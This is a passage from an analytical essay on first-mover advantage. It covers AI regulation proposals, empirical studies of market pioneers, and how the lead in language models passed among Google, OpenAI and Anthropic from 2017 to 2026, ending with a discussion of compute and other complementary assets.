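| MONITOR Act | Companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations and blocking, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
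| EU AI Act | The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |

All four measures rely on permission to operate. The MONITOR Act would require that permission in advance, while the EU can withdraw it after a model is on the market. None would open a developer's technology to competitors, as the 1956 decree did, so they would limit a frontier AI developer's decision rights without giving its business to someone else.

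### Dependence on the companies' expertise

A government that doesn't understand a model can't judge whether to approve it. Companies train the models, run most of the tests and know what went wrong. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups complained that lawmakers have no meaningful insight into what the models can do, and that voluntary disclosure goes only as far as the companies allow. The groups were arguing for mandatory audits, but their complaint also implies that formal powers may achieve little if officials must rely on the companies for the facts.

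Companies can also use their expertise to influence the rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make a dangerous release harder to stop. This is an opinion piece, and circulating the draft shows only that Anthropic tried to influence the law.

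The Pentagon dispute also offers some evidence that the government depends on developers. While the Pentagon barred its contractors from using Claude, it required Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that by August the government was discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model in several sensitive areas. But Hegseth had told the company that he had many other vendors to choose from, and a government depends much less on any one developer when several can do the job.

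The atomic bomb shows that experts can be indispensable without keeping control. The Army could not have built it without physicists, but it paid for the laboratories, owned the factories and could choose which physicists to consult. Frontier AI developers are in a stronger position because they have private investors and millions of civilian customers, and some control their own data centers. But the government can build up expertise outside the companies. The White House's AI task force has told frontier AI developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. This would give officials another source of information, though the companies would choose and pay the auditors.

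## How often first movers really lose

The explanations so far rest on famous losses, which can't show how often first movers lose. Writers retell the stories of EMI and Xerox because the outcomes are surprising. Suppose half of all first movers keep their markets, but books and business courses cover nine in ten of the losers and only one in ten of the winners. Out of 100 first movers, readers would hear about 45 losers and 5 winners, and might conclude that 90 percent lose. Henderson and Clark's study of aligner makers has a similar weakness.

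People often forget a first mover that disappears early and credit a successful follower with being first, so a loss can also look like a win. Few people remember MITS, which sold personal computers before Apple did, or Trommer's Red Letter, a light beer that came out 14 years before Miller Lite. To find out which error is larger, researchers have to identify the first mover in each of many markets and count how many lost. Nearly all of these counts cover first sellers, which researchers call pioneers.

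### Early evidence in favor of pioneers

The first large studies found that pioneers did well, as Golder and Tellis recount in *Pioneer Advantage* (1993). In 1985 William Robinson and Claes Fornell studied 371 consumer goods businesses in PIMS, a database in which companies described their own businesses. Pioneers had an average market share of 29 percent, compared with 17 percent for early followers and 12 percent for late entrants. Robinson found almost the same pattern in 1,209 industrial businesses.

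Glen Urban and colleagues got a similar result in 1986 from separate data on consumer brands. They estimated that the second brand to enter a market would get 71 percent of the pioneer's share, and the third 58 percent. With three brands, the pioneer's share of the market would therefore be 1 / (1 + 0.71 + 0.58), or about 44 percent. The magazine *Advertising Age* had reported in 1983 that 19 of 25 brands that led their markets in 1923 still did.

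A large market share doesn't prove that being first caused it. When Robinson and Fornell controlled for product quality, price, advertising and the number of competitors, the remaining effect of pioneering on share was slightly negative and not statistically significant. Being first may have helped these businesses build better products, or better businesses may have been more likely to go first.

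PIMS also had two serious flaws. It covered only businesses that still existed, and it relied on an employee to say whether the business had been "one of the pioneers". Fifty-two percent of businesses claimed to have been pioneers, including direct competitors.

### Counting the pioneers that failed

Golder and Tellis tried to avoid both problems by reading what people had written when the products were new. They examined about 500 brands in 50 product categories, using hundreds of articles and books. Their main figures come from 36 of the categories, because most of the others, such as flour and soap, were too old for anyone to identify the pioneer.

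Seventeen of the 36 pioneers, or 47 percent, had failed, meaning nobody still sold the product under the original brand. The average market share of all 36 was 10 percent, and only four, or 11 percent, still led their markets.

The failures explain about half of the difference from the earlier studies. The 19 surviving pioneers had an average market share of 19 percent. Including the 17 that had failed, each with a share of zero, lowers the average to 10 percent. Golder and Tellis think most of the remaining difference arose because companies in the surveys had wrongly called themselves pioneers. The *Advertising Age* list has the same problem. In the 12 of its categories where Golder and Tellis could identify the pioneer, only one long-lived leader, Crisco shortening, had been first.

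Golder and Tellis suspect that many of the supposed pioneers in the PIMS database were early leaders, the brands with the largest share when a market began to grow quickly. Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. Only 8 percent of them failed, 53 percent still led, and their average share was 28 percent, close to the PIMS figure for pioneers. These results don't show that waiting is the better strategy, because early leaders had by definition already outsold their competitors, and the comparison leaves out followers that waited as long and failed.

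Abel's doctoral thesis, *First Mover or Follower Advantage in a Dynamic Market* (1995), covers products closer to scientific breakthroughs. It examines 52 categories, half of them industrial, including the CT scanner, magnetic resonance imaging and the jet airliner. Early on, 28 of the 52 first sellers ranked among the top three in their markets. Later only four (8 percent) did, and the average market share of all 52 had fallen from 34 to 4 percent. All four were among the 35 that had introduced radically new products, so 11 percent of that group succeeded.

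Some of the other 48 didn't lose to a competitor. Regulators banned one product, the sweetener cyclamate, and the market for supersonic airliners never developed. Abel also tracked parent companies, so a first seller that was acquired counted as having lost its position. Searle, for example, introduced the sweetener aspartame in 1981, and Monsanto bought the company in 1985. Golder and Tellis tracked brands instead, so they counted RCA as a pioneer that still led in color television, although the French company Thomson owned the business by then. Abel's method is better for studying commercial control, because new owners make the decisions, but worse for studying income, because the buyer may have paid the old owners well.

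### Survival compared with early followers

To judge whether a failure rate of 47 percent is high, we need to know how often other new entrants fail. In 2002 Robinson and Sungwook Min compared pioneers with the companies that entered just after them. They used the *Thomas Register*, an annual directory of American manufacturers, to find 167 new markets for industrial goods.

| Still in the market after | 167 pioneers | 267 early followers |
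|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 87% | 70% |
| 10 years | 66% | 48% |

The pioneers' advantage came partly from the time they had without competitors. Counting the ten years from the first competitor's arrival shrinks the difference from 18 to 7 percentage points. The study also included only markets that lasted at least ten years, so it left out pioneers whose product nobody wanted.

Many of these markets were also narrow. The directory lists aisle lights separately from airport lights, and the first company to make aisle lights probably needed little new science. *Order of market entry and survival risk*, a Purdue University dissertation that Robinson supervised, therefore separated new products by how new they were. Among products that were only modest improvements, the 184 pioneers survived significantly more often than the 298 early followers. Among really new products, the 55 pioneers did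 not survive significantly more often than the 101 early followers. A sample this small could have missed a moderate difference, but the result does not support the idea that being first protects the seller of a breakthrough.

### Was Xerox the first to sell copiers?

Whether a company counts as a pioneer can depend on how broadly researchers define the market. Xerox counts as a follower, a pioneer or a latecomer under different definitions.

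| Market | First seller | How Xerox did |
|---|---|---|
| Office copiers | 3M, with the Thermofax in 1950 | Entered in 1959 and became the leader |
| Plain-paper copiers | Xerox, in 1959 | Created the market and led it |
| Small, reliable copiers | Xerox's competitors, in the mid-1970s | Entered years late, after losing half its share of the copier market |

Golder and Tellis used the first definition and counted Xerox as a successful follower, noting that about 30 companies were already making copying machines in 1959. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox pioneered the plain-paper copier. Reclassifying Xerox would raise the number of pioneers still leading from four to five out of 36, or from 11 to 14 percent. Coca-Cola appears in the study twice, as a follower in soft drinks and as the pioneer in cola.

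In 1993, Golder and Tellis defended their broad categories by arguing that a narrow enough definition can make any leader the pioneer of something, so that no evidence could count against pioneering. They group products that customers see as substitutes, which is sensible for a study of marketing. For a study of scientific breakthroughs, the narrower market is better in this case because the Thermofax used a different process that needed special paper. It is important to choose the definition before looking at who won.

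### Why being first can help or hurt

Lieberman and Montgomery argue that being first helps only if something stops followers from catching up. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The pioneer can keep its technology to itself, through patents, secrecy or faster learning.
- It can take scarce resources first, such as raw materials, good locations or a place in customers' minds.
- Customers may find it expensive to switch, for example because they have trained their staff on the pioneer's product.
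- Network effects may draw new customers to the product that already has the most users.

The second seldom makes a large difference in practice, according to Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage* (2010).

Followers have advantages too. They can learn from the pioneer's research, sell to customers the pioneer has taught to use the product, wait for a dominant design, and avoid the cost of earlier mistakes. A change in technology or in customers' needs can make the pioneer's lead worthless. Docutel introduced the automatic teller machine but lost its place when banks began to want computer systems for transferring money electronically. Success can also make a pioneer slow to respond, as it did Xerox.

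Pioneers now have less time to build these protections. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of 46 major innovations in which the average wait before a competitor entered fell from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for innovations between 1967 and 1986.

Network effects don't reliably protect the pioneer, either. *First in, First out* (2004) examined 45 office products and consumer durables and found that stronger network effects generally went with shorter survival for pioneers, possibly because customers can all gather around a follower's product instead. The opposite was true for radically new and technologically advanced products.

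Evidence on profits is less favorable to pioneers than evidence on market share. Boulding and Christen's *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage* (2003) found that pioneers earned more than followers for about 12 to 14 years and less after that, because their costs were higher. Being first could still be profitable overall. If it adds $1 to yearly profit for 13 years and then reduces it by $1 a year indefinitely, the early gain is worth $7.10 today and the later loss $2.90, at a discount rate of 10 percent.

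Whether studies find a first-mover advantage depends partly on how they measure success. Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon found in 1997 that studies using market share were far more likely to report an advantage for pioneers. When they excluded those studies and some other questionable methods, they found no evidence of an advantage.

Lieberman has become more skeptical of first-mover advantage over time. In 2012, he and Montgomery wrote that advantages in market share were fairly common but that the evidence on profit and survival was mixed. In UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* (2026), he says that "on balance, first-movers don't do well". He thinks researchers still haven't solved the problem of pioneers that disappeared without leaving a record. He advises industry giants to follow quickly, but thinks small start-ups'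 only good option is to pioneer, at least in a niche. His view is based on other people's studies, as he has never published a statistical study of the question himself.

### First movers that stayed ahead

Of Abel's four successes, two were Intel products, one was Bausch & Lomb's soft contact lenses and one was Sony's CD player. Golder and Tellis add Crisco, Coca-Cola and Bell's telephone company to the list. Lieberman and Montgomery name Amazon, eBay, FedEx and Samsung, which was first with several generations of memory chips.

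Most of these companies had more than an early start. Abel notes that Intel, Bausch & Lomb and Sony also led markets they hadn't pioneered, so they were probably strong competitors anyway. Samsung used the high profits it earned on each generation of chips, before competitors arrived, to develop the next. Amazon kept investing in its technology and infrastructure. Bell had important patents but still had to settle a patent dispute with Western Union, a much older telegraph company, by paying it 20 percent of revenue for 17 years.

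Studying only winners repeats the mistake of studying only famous losers, because many failed pioneers may have had the same qualities. *First to Market, First to Fail*, also by Tellis and Golder, in MIT Sloan Management Review, attributes lasting leadership to vision, persistence, commitment, innovation and the use of existing assets. Vision is easy to see in a company that has already won. Size is easier to measure in advance, and Abel found that large first sellers were not significantly more likely than small ones to stay among the leaders (2 of 21 versus 2 of 31).

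Company size did matter for who eventually won. Large incumbents made up 60 percent of the companies ranked in the top three in Abel's later period, although they had introduced only 27 percent of the products. This fits Teece's argument that companies that own production and sales operations tend to win, and it suggests that many large incumbents won as followers.

### What to expect for a new technology

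As a reasonable starting estimate, about one in ten first sellers of a new kind of product will still lead the market decades later, and about half will survive. The first figure is rough because it rests on four successes in 36 categories, which would be consistent with a true rate of about 3 to 26 percent even if Golder and Tellis had chosen the categories at random. Kellogg Insight's *The Second-Mover Advantage* (2013) cites a more favorable count, in which pioneers did better than late movers in 15 of 50 categories, but that is an easier test than leading the market.

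Most entrants in any market fail to lead it, and pioneers did about as well as the rest. Golder and Tellis studied about 500 brands in 50 categories, or roughly ten per category. A brand chosen at random therefore had about a 10 percent chance of being the leader, compared with 11 percent for pioneers. If the study missed some obscure brands, the average entrant's chance was lower, and pioneers did better than average. These figures suggest that first sellers usually lose their lead, but not that being first makes a company less likely to lead than its competitors.

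Consumer brands are weak evidence about scientific breakthroughs. Diet cola and frozen dinners needed little new science, and habit and taste matter more for them than for a medical scanner. Kellogg Insight suggests that pioneers benefit when quality is a matter of opinion, as with champagne, and that followers have a better chance when buyers can compare performance. The ulcer drug Zantac, for example, overtook an earlier drug partly because it had fewer side effects. Golder and Tellis also found that pioneers failed more often in durable goods, where technology changed more (67 percent), than in nondurable goods such as food and detergent (28 percent).

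The first company to sell a product is often not the scientific first mover. Golder and Tellis separately listed who had made the first working version of each product. Only three of the 36 market leaders were on that list: Crisco, Coca-Cola and Bell, which shared credit for the telephone with two other inventors. Of the three products, only the telephone was much of a scientific breakthrough.

Market share is also a poor measure of the control inventors have when they license their technology to other companies. The University of Toronto, for example, influenced the quality and price of other manufacturers' insulin through its licenses. No comparable count exists for laboratories that made a breakthrough work and then licensed it, sold it or did nothing with it, so one in ten is at best a loose guide for them.

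## How the lead in language models changed hands, 2017 to 2026

Those counts leave out breakthroughs such as Google's transformer, a design for language software. Google's researchers got it working in 2017, and the company published it for anyone to use. Five years later OpenAI, a much smaller company, built the world's most popular AI product on it. By 2026 another newcomer, Anthropic, had higher revenue than OpenAI. The outcome is still unknown, so this case is a harder test of the explanations than EMI or Xerox.

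### What Google invented and why it published it

A transformer is a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting a very large set of numbers called weights. Language models use it to predict the next word of a text. Earlier networks read one word at a time and tended to lose track of words from much earlier in the text. For each word, a transformer scores how relevant the others are, converts the scores into shares that add up to 100 percent, and mixes in information from the other words in those proportions. In "Her card had stopped working, so Maria called the bank", a large share for "card" helps the model treat "bank" as a company and not the side of a river. Engineers call this step attention, and the network repeats it in many layers. Because a transformer can process many words at once on graphics chips, training on enormous amounts of text became practical.

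Eight researchers described the transformer design in *Attention Is All You Need*. After three and a half days of training, their larger version beat every earlier system at translating English into German. Google's senior managers saw the work as one more interesting project. The company applied for patents mainly to defend itself in disputes, since it expected to profit from almost any advance in technology.

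That expectation was reasonable. Google began using transformers in its translation service in 2018 and in its search engine in 2019. When AT&T licensed the transistor, it had similarly hoped that outsiders would improve it. But AT&T charged for its licenses, while Google gave up control over how other companies used the transformer and received no payment.

Google also lost all eight inventors. One left before the paper appeared, and the last announced his departure in July 2023. Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI, and others started companies, including Cohere, which makes business software, and Character.AI, which makes chatbots. Advisor Perspectives (2023) put the combined value of the inventors' businesses at about $4.1 billion. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought back its co-founder Noam Shazeer, one of the eight.

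### Why Google held back its chatbot

Google had working chatbots before ChatGPT. Its engineers described one called Meena in 2020 and its successor, LaMDA, in 2021. Shazeer wanted Google to release them to the public, but it refused, and he left in 2021. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and Jakob Uszkoreit, who co-wrote the transformer paper with Shazeer, thinks Google could have matched it at about the same time or a year earlier.

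Google's managers worried about wrong answers, evidently with good reason. Language models sometimes make things up, and people expect a search engine to be right. In December 2022 Google's leaders told employees that the company had more reputation to lose than a start-up. Two months later, an advertisement for Google's first public chatbot, Bard, contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

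Google also had financial reasons to wait. A search engine has to answer in a fraction of a second at very little cost, which early language models could not do. Chatbots also threatened Google's search advertising, so the replacement effect discouraged it from releasing one. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later argued that Google had gained by letting others go first, because it could do more once people had seen how such a product worked. He may be right, but he also had an interest in defending the delay.

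Google behaved much like Xerox, which succeeded with the laser printer because the printer suited its copier business. Google used transformers in products it already sold. Its researchers understood the technology very well, so Henderson and Clark's explanation, that engineers overlook how a new design works, doesn't fit.

### How ChatGPT took the market

OpenAI's chief researcher, Ilya Sutskever, had worked at Google and knew the transformer team. Soon after the paper appeared, he suggested that his colleague Alec Radford try the design, which led to OpenAI's GPT models. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020. The model earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

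On November 30, 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free website where people could talk to a newer model. OpenAI had trained this model on people's ratings of its answers, so it followed instructions better than the original GPT-3. *Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj), a study of competition in AI, cites reports of more than 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Within a year, OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion. Google declared a "code red" and rushed to release its own chatbot.

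Google was the scientific first mover for the transformer, and OpenAI was probably the first to sell a general-purpose model based on it. Google had published a way to build language models, and OpenAI spent five years making them larger, training them to be useful and finding a form that ordinary people wanted. The usual account, in which Google invented the chatbot and OpenAI took it, leaves out much of that work.

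### Can a developer keep what it knows?

Like Google before it, OpenAI then had the problem of stopping others from using what it had learned. Azoulay and colleagues apply Teece's framework to AI and conclude that patents give a language model little protection. The transformer paper had made the main idea public, much AI research may be too abstract to patent, and patent offices work more slowly than the technology changes. Companies still apply for patents, but the researchers compare many of these patents to lottery tickets.

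Secrecy works better. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, design or training data. Much of the remaining knowledge is craft, such as a feel for which settings will work, and rivals can't learn it from a paper. For example, when Shazeer joined the transformer team, he rewrote the program and greatly improved the results. Azoulay and colleagues compare this knowledge with the know-how in early genetic engineering, which spread slowly because newcomers had to work beside the pioneers for a long time.

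Researchers take their know-how with them when they change companies. OpenAI gained Sutskever and Kaiser from Google but also lost a group of its own researchers, who founded Anthropic in 2021. California, where all three companies are based, doesn't enforce contracts that forbid employees from joining a competitor.

A model's weights are easier to take than the know-how behind them because they are just a file. In February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, released its language model Llama only to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights online, and hobbyists were soon running small versions on laptops. Meta was not selling Llama, so it lost no income, but it could no longer decide who used the model. Meta published the weights of the next version itself.

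In May 2023 somebody leaked an internal Google memo titled "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI". It argued that the leading companies would lose to outside developers who shared their work, because improving a freely available model was quickly becoming cheap. Azoulay and colleagues instead expect a few companies to keep their lead even if everybody understands the technology, because those companies control computing power and other scarce resources.

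A developer can also learn from a rival's model without seeing its weights. In distillation, it sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Stanford researchers showed in March 2023 that this can be cheap. For less than $600, they trained the smallest Llama on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model, and it handled simple instructions about as well as the OpenAI model did.

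Distillation is a new form of the disclosure problem that Arrow described. A customer can't take apart a model that runs in the developer's data center, as GE could with the EMI scanner it had bought, but every answer reveals a little of what the model has learned. The developer can forbid copying in its terms of use but may struggle to tell a copier from a heavy user. Distillation probably helps a follower catch up more than get ahead, since the follower needs a better model to copy.

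The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how quickly a secret method can lose its value. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and hid the full reasoning from users. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with free weights and a paper explaining its training. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Both accusers compete with the companies they accused, and it is hard to know how much the answers helped those companies.

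### How many months the leaders are ahead

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while customers can use a closed model only through its developer or the developer's partners. The time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones is a rough measure of how long a developer can keep an advantage. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by counting back from an open-weight model's release to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well.

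| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

The best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, was Kimi K3.1 Pro. When it came out on November 4, it matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model came out in the next 29 days, so by December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days.

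Other measurements of general ability give similar results. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla favors open models, but its estimate puts them slightly further behind than Raschka's does.

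The true lag is probably longer. A closed model may have reached a given score months before its release. Public test questions can also end up in training data, which makes a model look better than it is. A comparison of 17 tests in 2026 found open-weight models roughly four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Barry puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

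Even ten months is short compared with the 3.4 years that competitors took on average to follow major innovations between 1967 and 1986, so the memo's author was right that knowledge of how to build a good model would spread quickly.

### Why customers still pay for closed models

The memo's prediction about who would win has been less accurate. Open-weight models account for 19 percent of business usage but only 4 percent of spending, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on how businesses buy AI. If both shares cover the same customers, businesses spend between five and six times as much per unit of usage on closed models (96/81, or 1.19) as on open-weight models (4/19, or 0.21). The real difference may be smaller, because the spending figure may leave out what companies pay to run open-weight models on their own computers.

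Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, explains that many customers accept the higher price because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, while open ones make the older tasks cheap. A closed developer can therefore earn a good deal from a lead of a few months, but only if it keeps producing better models. Suppose a model earns $1 billion a month until a free one matches it four months later. A developer that stops there earns $4 billion in total, while one that releases a better model every four months keeps earning $1 billion a month.

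This could change if free models become good enough for most paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, but that newer open-weight models can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. Menlo Ventures reports that open-weight models' share of usage rose from 11 to 19 percent in a year.

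### Google's recovery

Google combined its two main AI laboratories in 2023 and put its Gemini models into products people already used. In November 2025 it released Gemini 3, and this time OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red and told employees to prioritize improving ChatGPT.

Asad Ramzanali and Joel Thayer attribute much of Google's recovery to distribution. By May 2026 more than 43 percent of Google searches returned an AI summary, so Google didn't have to persuade people to visit a new website. In January 2026 Apple also agreed to use Gemini in Siri, its voice assistant. Ramzanali and Thayer want the courts to break up Google, so they have reason to emphasize its power over distribution. But their argument is plausible, and GE's experience with the CT scanner was similar. Both companies entered late with flawed products and had customers waiting when better ones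 were ready.

Distribution can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini also got much better. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, a little behind the leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe this in *The Epoch Brief* as the closest Gemini had been to the frontier since February.

ChatGPT's lead in users has shrunk accordingly. OpenAI announced in early August 2026 that ChatGPT had reached a billion monthly users, and Google announced the same for Gemini five days later. These totals count someone who opened the app once the same as someone who used it every day, so they can't show which product people rely on more. In December, *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) still described ChatGPT as dominant among consumers, although its lead was shrinking quickly.

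### Anthropic passes OpenAI in revenue

Anthropic focused on business customers, and above all on programming. Its revenue grew about ninefold in 2025, according to You and Bye, and even faster in early 2026, after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, a model that could carry out long programming tasks with little supervision.

News reports often mix two kinds of revenue figures. Booked revenue is what a company earned in a past period. A run rate takes recent revenue, often a single month's, and extends it to a full year. If a company is growing quickly, its run rate is much higher than its revenue in any past year. A company that earned $2.7 billion, $3.3 billion and $4 billion in three successive months would book $10 billion for the quarter, but its run rate based on the last month would be $48 billion (12 × $4 billion).

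| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate, summer 2026 | Over $40 billion (August) | $65 billion (end of July) |
| Booked revenue, second quarter of 2026 | About $6.7 billion | About $11.6 billion |
| Booked revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | About $17 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $10.9 billion | $567 million |

The run rates come from You and Bye, who note that Anthropic's is from a press report. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports Anthropic's third-quarter results from its filing to sell shares to the public. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an unnamed person familiar with the figures for OpenAI's third-quarter revenue. It also reports that Anthropic grew about 47 percent over the quarter, which implies the second-quarter figure of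 about $11.6 billion and that Anthropic was already ahead by then.

The companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes sales made by its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). If a customer paid a partner $100 and the partner kept $20, Anthropic would report $100, and OpenAI might report $80. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Anthropic's $17 billion would fall to OpenAI's $10 billion only if its partners kept 41 percent of it.

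Run rates are even less reliable. According to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI reported a run rate of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic received 55 percent of what businesses spent on direct access to models for their own software in 2026, up from 40 percent a year earlier. OpenAI's share rose from 27 to 31 percent, and Google's fell from 21 to 9 percent. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in a high figure, but booked revenues also show Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. Google's 9 percent probably understates its position, because Google sells much of its AI as part of its office software and cloud services, as Pejic points out.

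Neither company has made much profit despite high revenue. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and then a loss in the third, while OpenAI's losses exceeded its revenue. Anthropic leads in sales, but it is too early to tell who will earn a lasting profit from the technology.

### What each view would have predicted

Whether Google seems to have lost, won or survived depends on the date. In early 2023 it looked like another Xerox, because it had invented the transformer and let OpenAI sell it. Techzine's *How Google created the transformer model but lost the AI race* repeated the judgment that Google had lost, even after the release of Gemini 2.0. In late 2025, when Gemini 3 was ahead and OpenAI was in a code red, Google seemed to be winning and might have been compared to GE. In December 2026 it has about as many monthly users as ChatGPT and a model close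 to the best, but only a small share of direct business spending.

The scorecard below reconstructs what a supporter of each view could reasonably have expected in 2017, when Google published the transformer paper, and at the end of 2022, just after ChatGPT came out.

| View | Expectation in 2017 | Expectation at the end of 2022 | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control goes to whoever owns production and sales | Google keeps control, since it has the users, data centers and money | Google overtakes OpenAI | Google lost its lead, then largely recovered, but Anthropic has the most revenue from selling models directly |
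| Inventors fail through their own organizations | Google protects search, and a newcomer sells the first successful product | Google keeps hesitating, as Xerox did | Right about 2022, wrong about the recovery |
| Inventors give up control by choice | Google keeps the invention, and small laboratories sell or find partners | OpenAI leaves sales to a larger company | Google gave the transformer away, while OpenAI and Anthropic found partners but kept selling under their own names |
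| Governments decide who keeps control | Governments step in once the technology matters for defense | The same, probably within a few years | The U.S. government restricted Anthropic in 2026 but did not determine which company led |
| Being first makes little difference | No reason to expect Google to lead | OpenAI will probably lose its lead eventually | OpenAI leads among consumers but not in revenue |

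The view that organizations fail from within best explains events up to 2022. Google had everything it needed, including a working chatbot, and chose not to release it. The view about production and sales better explains what happened after 2022, because Google's existing products gave Gemini hundreds of millions of users. The two views are compatible if a threat can change an incumbent's behavior. Once ChatGPT existed, holding back a chatbot no longer protected Google's search business, so Google had far more reason to act, as Gilbert and Newbery's argument implies.

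Neither view predicted Anthropic's rise. Azoulay and colleagues used Teece's framework to forecast a concentrated market in which established companies could confine newcomers to building applications on their models. The market is concentrated, with three companies receiving 95 percent of the spending Menlo Ventures measured. But 86 percent goes to Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell their own models, although both rent computing power from larger companies.

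In Golder and Tellis's study, 11 percent of first sellers still led their markets, compared with 53 percent of early leaders. OpenAI was arguably both a first seller and an early leader, and four years are too few to tell which figure better indicates its prospects.

Anthropic's rise more closely resembles the early CT scanner market, where the lead went to whoever had the best machine. Switching between models is also easier than replacing a scanner. According to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, the lead passed from OpenAI to Google to Anthropic between fall 2025 and spring 2026, and several business customers were avoiding long commitments so they could change suppliers again.

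## Who owns what a frontier AI developer needs

Anthropic and OpenAI lead in selling AI models to businesses, but they depend on other companies' data centers to train and run them. Several of these suppliers also own shares in the two developers and sell competing models. By Teece's argument, the suppliers should get most of the profit if the models are easy to copy. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have earned a great deal from the two developers, but so far they have gained little power over what the developers build or release.

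### Six assets that could favor incumbents

In 2024, Azoulay and colleagues forecast that the AI market would be concentrated because incumbents would control six complementary assets. They expected patents and secrecy to slow rivals without keeping them out for long.

| Asset | How it could keep newcomers out | Scarce in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, the chips and data centers for training and running models | Few companies can afford enough of it to train a leading model | Yes |
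| Model serving, or delivering answers to customers | It takes still more compute, and customers like tools built into products they already use | Yes, though developers can rent it |
| Safety and governance procedures | Regulators and customers may trust companies with a record of testing | Partly |
| Benchmarks, the standard tests of a model's ability | Developers that create the tests can influence how buyers compare models | No |
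| Private training data | Rivals can't train on material they can't get or afford to license | Partly |
| Data network effects | More users give more feedback, which improves the model and attracts more users | Little sign of it |

Compute is the clearest case. In 2024 Meta planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's best chips by the end of the year, worth about $10 billion at retail prices. By October 2026 Anthropic alone had committed at least $475 billion to future cloud services, which run in other companies' data centers, according to its filing to sell shares, as reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Even buyers with enough money may have to wait for capacity. Foley (2025) reported that Microsoft expected to be short of cloud capacity until after June 2026, and AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* mentions delayed deliveries of outside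 capacity in the following quarter.

Free model weights don't solve this problem. Azoulay and colleagues point out that Meta could give away a Llama model and still decide how to train the next one, because it owned the compute. They also mention methods that might make compute less important, such as adapting a large model to a new task without retraining all of it. These methods help people who build on existing models but haven't reduced what leading developers spend.

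The same researchers stressed the cost of serving customers and cited a rough estimate that running ChatGPT for a week might cost more than training GPT-4 had. Kahn reports a different balance at Anthropic, which in the first half of 2026 spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models. The second figure covers all the company's experiments, not just the training of one model, but it still suggests that a shortage of compute would threaten Anthropic's next model more than its current one.

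Private data seems less decisive. Much training material, such as forum posts, product reviews and newspaper articles, is easy to find, but the right to use it is uncertain. If courts require licenses, perhaps only rich companies could afford enough. But open-weight models have come within months of the best closed ones, probably with some help from distillation, so private data can't be a very strong barrier.

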